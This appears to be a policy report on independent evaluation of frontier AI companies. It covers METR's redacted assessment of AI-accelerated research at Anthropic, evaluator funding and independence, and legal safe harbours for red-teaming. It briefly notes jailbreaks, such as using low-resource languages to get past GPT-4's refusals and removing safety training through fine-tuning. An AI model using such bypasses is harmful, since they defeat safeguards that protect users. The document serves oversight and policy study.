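METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but it considered that number very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae explained that people had answered with little thought, and that a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would hold progress back much within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the project and was not confident. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly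 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence.

METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as well as the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR responded with a table of the key evidence that it could and could not discuss. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, describes the table. METR warned there that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted. It also said that much of the missing evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together, so there is no reason to think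 that the full report contains a proof.

The redactions soon hampered public debate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord offered another reading of the benchmark scores. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argued that, allowing for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. Both may be right. METR said the redacted evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously, but Ord cannot check whether it should have. Outsiders can check a little using public data. An economist, Karthik Tadepalli, tried to cast doubt on the result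 this way and came away convinced.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters because Anthropic's early-warning threshold is 2. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". By the time AI has doubled the pace of research, Anthropic plans to have much stronger protection against theft and to monitor everything in its AI development. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it had not reached the threshold and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2".

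METR reviewed the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as ETV Bharat reported. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. This is technically consistent with Anthropic's statement that the figure was below 2, but readers told only that may well imagine 1.3, and they would think differently about the risk if they knew it was 1.97. The estimate is also too uncertain to show whether the company was above or below 2. METR's later figure of 1.9, for example, had a confidence interval that extended well past 2.

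Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the November report, said that Anthropic seemed to her to have crossed the threshold already. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic soon said the same in a filing for its stock market launch, citing its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but had not said what it would do.

METR had seen a similar weakness in the risk report Anthropic published in February. In the May review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up short of full automation. It also thought that a staff survey Anthropic cited was too small and too loosely worded to be much evidence about risk. On both occasions, the contract let METR publish its disagreement with the company it was reviewing. Under the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer could have legally blocked publication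 of a disagreement that depended on private numbers.

### Evidence or verdicts

Six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their conclusions. She was writing for herself and not for METR. In her view, AI companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore sees limited use in an auditor certifying that a company meets its standards, because nobody knows what the standards should be. She thinks the world first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies are doing to manage it.

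Cotra expects three benefits from publishing that evidence. Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is hard to do in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from going fast, could join the discussion about standards. And readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether it investigated carefully or favoured the company. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to trust every judgement call on a hard scientific question.

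The first benefit Cotra describes is that competitors can read the evidence and copy what works, but Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that competitors would do exactly that. This is partly because the two have different evidence in mind. If one company publishes a better way to monitor its agents and the others adopt it, everyone is safer. If it publishes which uses of AI sped up its research most, the others may go faster too, and METR thinks that speed is itself a source of risk. The evidence about risk in the November report was largely evidence about how to go faster, which made it an unusually hard case for Cotra's principle.

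McCandlish also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial interest in how the report looked. It is not obvious whether this interest favored disclosure, since some investors would welcome the news that a company was progressing twice as fast. McCandlish said he thought Anthropic had made the right call but that the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

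The case for secrecy is weaker for some kinds of evidence than for others. A competitor would learn a lot from a breakdown of which training methods had improved and by how much, but much less from a description of how METR weighed conflicting signs or a rough count of how many lines of evidence supported each side. The bottleneck analysis may be the most unfortunate omission. METR was not confident in its conclusion there and could have used criticism from outside economists and computer scientists, but they have hardly any of the analysis to criticise.

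A company could also show the full evidence to a few people who are bound to keep it secret. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator with no ties to METR could read it and say whether it reached the same conclusion. Either course would provide some of Cotra's third benefit, a check on the evaluator, without giving competitors a roadmap. Neither would provide the second benefit, because most scientists still couldn't see the evidence.

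METR judged its own work by Cotra's standard and said the November report did not achieve transparency about the evidence. Its investigation of the Hugging Face hack came closer. Cotra notes that the investigators published an appendix on their methods but not their prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

### What evaluators leave out themselves

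An evaluator may leave material out of a report to protect its relationship with a company, even if the company has no contractual right to remove it. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with developers and that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. This reliance was one reason METR offered companies a silent exit. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

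Cutting a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing, but METR may have treated flattering claims more leniently. If it cut weak criticism and kept equally weak praise, the report would make the companies look better than the evidence justified, even though METR could defend each cut individually. METR mentioned only unflattering claims, and readers can't check how it treated the others.

Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback. A government deciding which company to inspect first, or an employee deciding where to work, would like to know whether one developer monitors its agents much less closely than another. METR had an unusual opportunity to compare developers because it had studied four companies over the same month. It had reasons for holding back, since a company that expected to come last in a public ranking might refuse to take part next time. But holding back for that reason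 gives the developers with the most to hide the most influence over what METR can publish about any of them.

The investigators of the Hugging Face hack also admitted that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in. METR stood by its findings in both cases, and neither admission shows that it reached a false conclusion. Few evaluators describe such pressures, so it would be a mistake to trust METR less than an evaluator that has said nothing about them.

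### What a redaction statement can reveal

A redaction statement is an evaluator's public note on whether anything important to its conclusions is missing. METR opened the Frontier Risk Report by stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In its November report, METR had to tell readers that most of its best evidence was missing. The conclusions of the Frontier Risk Report are therefore easier to check. A statement can also show which way the missing evidence points, as METR did when it said that the redacted material had made it take the doubling more seriously.

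An evaluator has to see what a company removed from a report to write honestly about the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted version for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR included a synopsis of the redactions in its review. In these cases the redactions were in Anthropic's own reports, so METR was telling the public about material the company had withheld.

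The statement still depends on what the evaluator considers important. METR called this a subjective judgement. It said that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, but it didn't consider these details relevant enough to mention individually. Another evaluator might have listed them.

A redaction statement also doesn't cover evidence that was never in the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February report. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. A company can therefore publish a report with no redactions and very little evidence. The statement also doesn't cover information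 that the company refuses to show the evaluator, which is why METR's October proposal asked for openness about limits on access too.

A redaction statement also doesn't reveal self-censorship unless the evaluator volunteers it. If METR decides not to write an unflattering sentence, the company has nothing to redact, and METR can truthfully report that nothing important was redacted. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report know about the omitted claims only because METR described them in a separate note on its independence. Nor can the statement warn anyone about a report that a company has blocked, because it is printed in the report itself.

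## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it found that its need for good relations with them affected its judgement. Fees are the most obvious way an evaluator can depend on the developer it assesses, but an evaluator that refuses them still needs the developer to grant it access.

### Six ways to depend on a developer

Suppose a small evaluator earns $2 million a year, $1.2 million of it from one developer. If a harsh report has a one-in-four chance of ending that contract, publishing it costs the evaluator an expected $300,000 a year. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on an assessment's results. That rules out a bonus for a good score, but the evaluator may still fear losing the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?"

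Free computing credits are a less visible form of payment. Long tests of a leading model are expensive to run, and developers often let evaluators run them for free. An evaluator that lost its credits could buy the same usage of a public model but would have less money for staff.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe two ties that individual evaluators can have to AI developers. Some people with the skills to evaluate AI models used to work for the developers and hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a developer later, as regulators sometimes join the firms they once oversaw. An evaluation company can also hope for future contracts with a developer that has never paid it. Every evaluator that needs private access depends on the developer to invite it again.

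Disclosure works best for fees, credits and shares, because the evaluator can state their value when the report is published and readers can decide how far to discount the findings. It does not remove the incentive. Shares are the easiest of the three to deal with, since an evaluator can keep anyone who holds them off the assessment.

An evaluator's hopes of future jobs or access are much harder to disclose. It can't usefully report that one of its researchers might apply to OpenAI in two years. A cooling-off period, which bars people from moving straight between evaluators and developers, deals with this better than disclosure does. Disclosure helps even less with the need to be invited back, because almost every evaluator with private access has that need, and admitting it doesn't show readers which sentences the evaluator softened.

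An evaluator also needs permission to disclose the terms of its contract. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat those terms as confidential, and they would normally include the fee.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that it had written with dozens of mathematicians. It did not tell the public that OpenAI had funded the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper.

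In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

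None of this shows that OpenAI trained on them. But people who read about the 25% score in December could not have known that the company reporting it had also commissioned the test and held most of the answers. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it got about 10%. The gap doesn't prove cheating either, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, Epoch had updated the problem set, and OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power.

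Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access from then on. It also withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, so that it could compare a model's score on those with its score on the rest. If a model did much better on the problems whose answers OpenAI held, this would suggest that the answers had leaked into training. The withheld set is the more useful change, since it lets Epoch test for the harm readers were worried about. SecureBio takes a similar precaution with its biology tests, keeping some tasks entirely private and regularly comparing models' performance on them with their performance on the others.

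### Where the money comes from

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR reported to the US tax authority for 2024. METR has clearly grown, but the comparison exaggerates its growth because commitments may cover several years. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a philanthropic initiative had raised about $38 million for a project that METR shared with the research organisation RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, more than the total contributions it reported for that year. A year before the $71 million announcement, METR was seeking less, about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

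METR gets its money from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, from individual donors, and from the British government's AISI. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies or donations made at their direction. It accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, but its funding page doesn't give their value. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Apart from the tokens, METR is therefore financially independent of the companies, but not of governments.

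AVERI has a similar policy. MINT Research reports that it refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six developers, including Google DeepMind, whose model it tested in the secure-enclave pilot. It took no payment for that test.

Other evaluators do take developers' money. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or credits, and says that some decline. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money from others. It states in each public report whether it received funding. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

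Investors have also begun to fund evaluators. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investment makes a company less dependent on any one customer for a while, though investors eventually expect it to bring in revenue.

An evaluator's other business can affect its independence more than its fee for the evaluation does. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company to assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. Scale's main business was supplying training data for AI, so it would be assessing models built by the kind of company it sold to. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. Being chosen by a government did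 not keep Scale independent of the industry. Four months later Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its founder.

### What evaluators require of themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the open letter of September 2026, had by then already written a standard for individual assessments, called AEF-1. METR, whose staff contributed to it, describes its subject as the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. SecureBio also helped to write it and has set out its main requirements, along with how SecureBio meets them:

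- On access, the evaluator should get enough to support its conclusions. SecureBio asks for a version close to the one customers will receive and another without safety filters or safety training. It says in its report which versions it had and whether they were sufficient.
- On independence, the evaluator should minimise conflicts of interest and keep control of its methods and analysis. SecureBio accepts no payment that depends on results and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its research. It discloses other conflicts as well as funding.
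- On transparency, the evaluator should explain its methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. Developers see SecureBio's report beforehand and can have confidential business information removed, but they can't remove results merely because these are unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These rules would have exposed the FrontierMath funding from the start. But they allow an evaluator to take the developer's money, and SecureBio describes no outside body that checks whether members comply. A contract can also leave the rule on redaction with little effect. Anthropic may not be able to remove an unfavourable result from a SecureBio report, but under the lowest of its three tiers it can refuse to approve SecureBio's review of its risk report.

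Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules for full audits. Besides disclosure of financial relationships, they call for cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit work in either direction, and for standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

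The same paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An assurance level describes how much the auditor still has to take on trust, whereas the three Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues list what an evaluator may use.

| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
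| AAL-2 | A broader view of risk across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller examination of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Conclusions strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels make it harder for a company to present a brief test as a thorough audit. But an auditor could reach AAL-2 while earning most of its income from the company, so readers would need to know both the level and who paid. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, which would gain work or influence if companies adopted the paper's proposals.

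### Why the choice matters even when nobody pays

A developer can influence an assessment by choosing who carries it out. Suppose five evaluators are equally careful and honest but differ in how severely they judge ambiguous evidence, and that their severity follows a normal distribution. The mildest of the five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations milder than the mean. A developer that has read their earlier reports and always invites the mildest will get flattering assessments, even if all five work for free and report exactly what they conclude.

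A developer that wants people to believe its safety claims has a reason to choose a demanding evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited METR to send embedded evaluators after METR had publicly criticised the terms of its work with them. But the public can see only which evaluators the companies chose, not which ones they passed over or why.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has tested experimentally whether AI evaluators report differently when someone other than the developer chooses and pays them. The closest evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit regular environmental audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for some of the plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of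 Polluting Firms*, 2013).

They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years, while the others continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers made four changes at once:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
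4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched these checks.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. They reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when about 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

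Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is the most useful result for AI because it suggests that the false reports came more from the terms of the work than from the auditors' character.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. An AI company that paid into a common pool but kept the right to choose its evaluator therefore couldn't cite the Gujarat result as support for its scheme.

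The two industries also differ greatly. In Gujarat, a second technician could measure the same chimney soon afterwards and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model might escape human control, so two honest teams could disagree. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a regulator with the power to close them, which gave the plants a reason to reduce their pollution once the reports became accurate. There are only a handful of AI companies, and in most places they face no comparable regulator. Finally, the old audits in Gujarat were routinely false, while there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. If AI evaluators mostly err by leaving things out, better incentives might improve their reports much less than they improved Gujarat's audits.

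Repeated measurement seems the easiest of the four changes to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, and the developer would only have to keep that version available. This would catch false or careless scores on well-defined tasks, but not criticisms that the first evaluator chose not to make.

### Five remedies and their costs

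The main proposals change who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, or both. The table shows what the developer would still control under each proposal on its own.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Developers jointly | The fund | Access, and its own contribution if the levy is voluntary |
| Random or regulator assignment | Usually the developer | Chance or the regulator | The fee, unless someone sets it centrally |
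| Rotation | The developer | The developer, from a changing list | The fee and most of the choice |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually the developer, by granting access | Access and credits |
| Government funding | Taxpayers | The government, if it commissions the work | Access, where agreements are voluntary |

Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed case for a pooled levy. They suggest that each leading company contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, so no assessor would have a commercial relationship with the company it was assessing. The main objection is that all the companies in the pool may prefer lenient assessors. Putting competitors in charge of a shared fund also raises antitrust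 concerns. Koivula and Tlaie would therefore have an independent non-profit run it, with representatives of industry and civil society. But they also want the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, to start the fund, and companies that can stop contributing will have influence over whoever runs it.

Random assignment prevents developers from picking the mildest evaluator. It works badly when evaluators are few and specialized, because a draw could assign biologists to investigate deception. Developers also have a legitimate interest in who handles their secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A regulator could partly address these concerns by approving evaluators for particular subjects and levels of security, then drawing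 from those who qualify. This would require more qualified evaluators than now exist.

Rotating evaluators would limit how long each could depend on one developer. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation for assessors that work with a single company, and compare it with the rules for auditors of listed companies in Britain. The drawback is that an evaluator might need months to understand a developer's training and monitoring systems, and would then have to hand over to a team that knows neither. Because the field is so small, the departing evaluator might also expect the company to invite it back a few years later.

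Philanthropic funding already pays for much of the most independent work. Koivula and Tlaie called this funding "unpredictable and insufficient" in July 2025. METR's fundraising since then makes "insufficient" less convincing for METR, but not for smaller groups. The funding is still unpredictable because donors can change their minds. A donor who gives because they fear losing control of AI may also be disappointed by a report that finds little danger, so an evaluator that relies on such donors could feel pressure in the opposite direction from one that relies on developers. It may also neglect risks that interest its donors less.

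Government funding could be larger and steadier, and a government can require access by law. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom proposes that governments license private evaluators, an approach California has begun to write into law. The main objection is that governments have their own interests in the result. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may not welcome a finding that would slow them down, and it can cut an evaluator's budget as easily as a company can cancel a contract.

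## Legal protection for testing without an invitation

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without being chosen or paid by its developer. These uninvited testers matter because invited evaluators are few and cover a narrow range of harms. For example, all four organisations in OpenAI's embedded programme work on alignment and safeguards.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some findings by uninvited testers. One group got past GPT-4's refusals by using languages with little training data. Others removed models' safety training through the developers' fine-tuning services. An artist documented a "visual plagiarism problem" in the image generator Midjourney.

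Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but applicants may never hear back. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps.

### What a tester risks

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do, and its terms of service make the list legally binding. Usage policies typically forbid jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and requests for material such as hate speech. A tester who wants to know whether a model will write hate speech has to ask it to, which breaks the rules even if the model refuses.

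A tester's most likely penalty is losing their account. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check what those researchers had done. Midjourney suspended people most often, and it repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account. An academic may also lose an account they need for unrelated research.

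A developer could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues cite legal action against security researchers under the first law, but no case in which an AI developer sued someone for a safety test. The closest example is OpenAI's allegation, in its defence against a copyright suit by the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

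Researchers who fear these penalties may choose milder tests, delay publication or share results only with close contacts. Some also worry about their chances of working for the companies later, according to a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway. It leaves out anyone who gave up, so nobody knows how much testing the fear has prevented.

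### Two promises and the duties that go with them

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises, and researchers also supported the idea in an open letter that year. One promise is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. The company would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the tests. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

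Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would have applications for access reviewed independently, let researchers appeal against suspensions through a transparent process, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly banned. It could not refuse research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and leave other people's data alone. If they came across such data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

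A developer can waive only its own legal claims. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, whatever the purpose, and a developer cannot promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance or pass laws for this kind of testing.

### From the 2024 survey to the rules of 2026

The paper also compared the policies of seven companies. The table shows what it found in early 2024.

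| Company | Promise of legal protection | Appeal against a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only; Anthropic alone judged good faith | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only; Meta alone judged good faith | None found |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed adversarial tests if the tester reported harmful outputs | None found |
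| Google | None found | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

OpenAI had added model safety to its promise after reading a draft of the paper, though the wording left some doubt about which tests qualified. The promises from Anthropic and Meta were weaker than they looked, because each company alone decided what counted as good faith and could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

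Appeals had become more common by October 2026. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese guide to the three services' rules, describes how to appeal at each. OpenAI has a web form, Google sends instructions with its notice, and Anthropic has a form that users can reach only by logging in to their banned account, if the system lets them. None of the three companies had published a standard deadline for deciding appeals. Jailbreaks could still put an account at risk on all three services, and the guide warns readers not to assume that the companies accept research or testing.

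A dispute that month showed how a company can misjudge a researcher. After a researcher who posts as log4j wrote about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, OpenAI disabled the researcher's account for "cyber abuse". According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, log4j had used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to examine the televisions. Kiến Thức reports that log4j denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit weaknesses. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, said that Codex users should not lose their accounts just for taking devices apart, called the blocks largely accidental and promised a fix.

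The Log4j requests were not tests of OpenAI's models, but the filters that flagged them would probably also flag requests that test whether a model will help with hacking, because those look even more like an attack.

### The copyright petition of 2024

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. An existing exemption covered good-faith security research, but researchers weren't sure it protected someone testing a chatbot for racial bias. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics asked the office to extend it to "trustworthiness" research, which would include tests for discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement.

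The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support, stressing the value of such research, and Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration backed an exemption. The opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the exemption could cover any disc player with AI in it, and that contracts, not copyright law, were holding researchers back.

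Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, largely agreed about the contracts. According to the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the petitioners had to show that their research was probably lawful under copyright law and that section 1201 was impeding it. She accepted the first point but not the second, because the companies run these models on their own servers and can close an account regardless of section 1201. She also doubted that a tester who gets past a refusal gains access to any copyrighted work, since the tester may never reach the model itself.

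Perlmutter used the researchers' own evidence to support her conclusion. Longpre and colleagues had written that testers favoured Meta's Llama models because they could download them and work without fear of a ban. If section 1201 had been the obstacle, she would have expected evidence of trouble with downloaded models too, but the petitioners offered none. The Copyright Office denied the exemption in October 2024. Suzy Wilson, an official there, said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the denial was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

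The Copyright Office's reasoning helped researchers more than its decision did. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office made clear that three common methods do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, getting round limits on the number of requests, and opening a new account after a ban. The article was written by people who had worked on the Hacking Policy Council's side and so had an interest in calling this a win. It also acknowledges that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may still apply.

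Perlmutter was right that an exemption would not have restored anyone's account. It would only have removed one of the legal threats that add to researchers' fear of a ban. She suggested that Congress might act, and invited researchers to return to the next proceeding, due in 2027, if they could show harm from section 1201 itself.

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and its definition of good faith refers to security flaws, so it may not cover a study of political bias.

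### HackerOne's standard promise

Companies can offer protection without waiting for Congress. HackerOne runs a platform on which companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, often for a reward. In January 2026 it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026).

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits a company to three things:

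- It exempts good-faith AI research, "on a limited basis", from any terms that would interfere with it.
- It won't sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections.
- If someone else takes legal action, it will make known, on request, that the research was in good faith.

Good faith means testing an AI system for flaws or unintended outcomes in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make the system or its users safer. The term "unintended outcome" extends the definition beyond security. A researcher who takes sensitive data, copies the system to build a rival, or withholds findings until the company pays may fall outside the definition.

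HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the accompanying guidance, addresses the weakness that Longpre and colleagues found at Anthropic and Meta. It says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice. However, neither rule appears in the statement itself, and the guidance does not say who would settle a dispute.

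The statement has other gaps. It makes no explicit promise about suspending accounts. It covers only the company's own systems, so a model developer that adopts it can't protect someone who tests the model through another firm's app. It also applies only to research that the tester reports to the company while the programme is active, so it is unclear whether unfinished work is protected.

HackerOne enables its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to switch on the AI safe harbour themselves. A badge on a company's programme page shows that it has adopted a safe harbour. The launch announcement named Anthropic and several other HackerOne customers but did not say that any of them had adopted the AI safe harbour.

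### Attackers who claim to be researchers

A legal safe harbour still lets a company judge a tester's conduct afterwards. Someone who used a model's answers to commit fraud, or never reported the flaw, has broken the conditions and can still be sued. A developer who fears that attackers will call themselves researchers to escape punishment therefore has only a weak objection to the safe harbour. The threat of a breach-of-contract claim probably deters few criminals anyway.

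The objection is much stronger against a promise not to suspend accounts. If a model has already explained how to make a weapon, the user still has that information even if they are later found to have acted in bad faith. Genuine researchers can also be dangerous. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports one case in which a company worried about the research itself.

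Small error rates in review could also lead a company to lift its controls for more outsiders than researchers. Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts, of which 40 belong to good-faith testers. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the testers but wrongly accepts 5% of everyone else would exempt 36 testers and 48 other people, though most of the 48 might only be curious.

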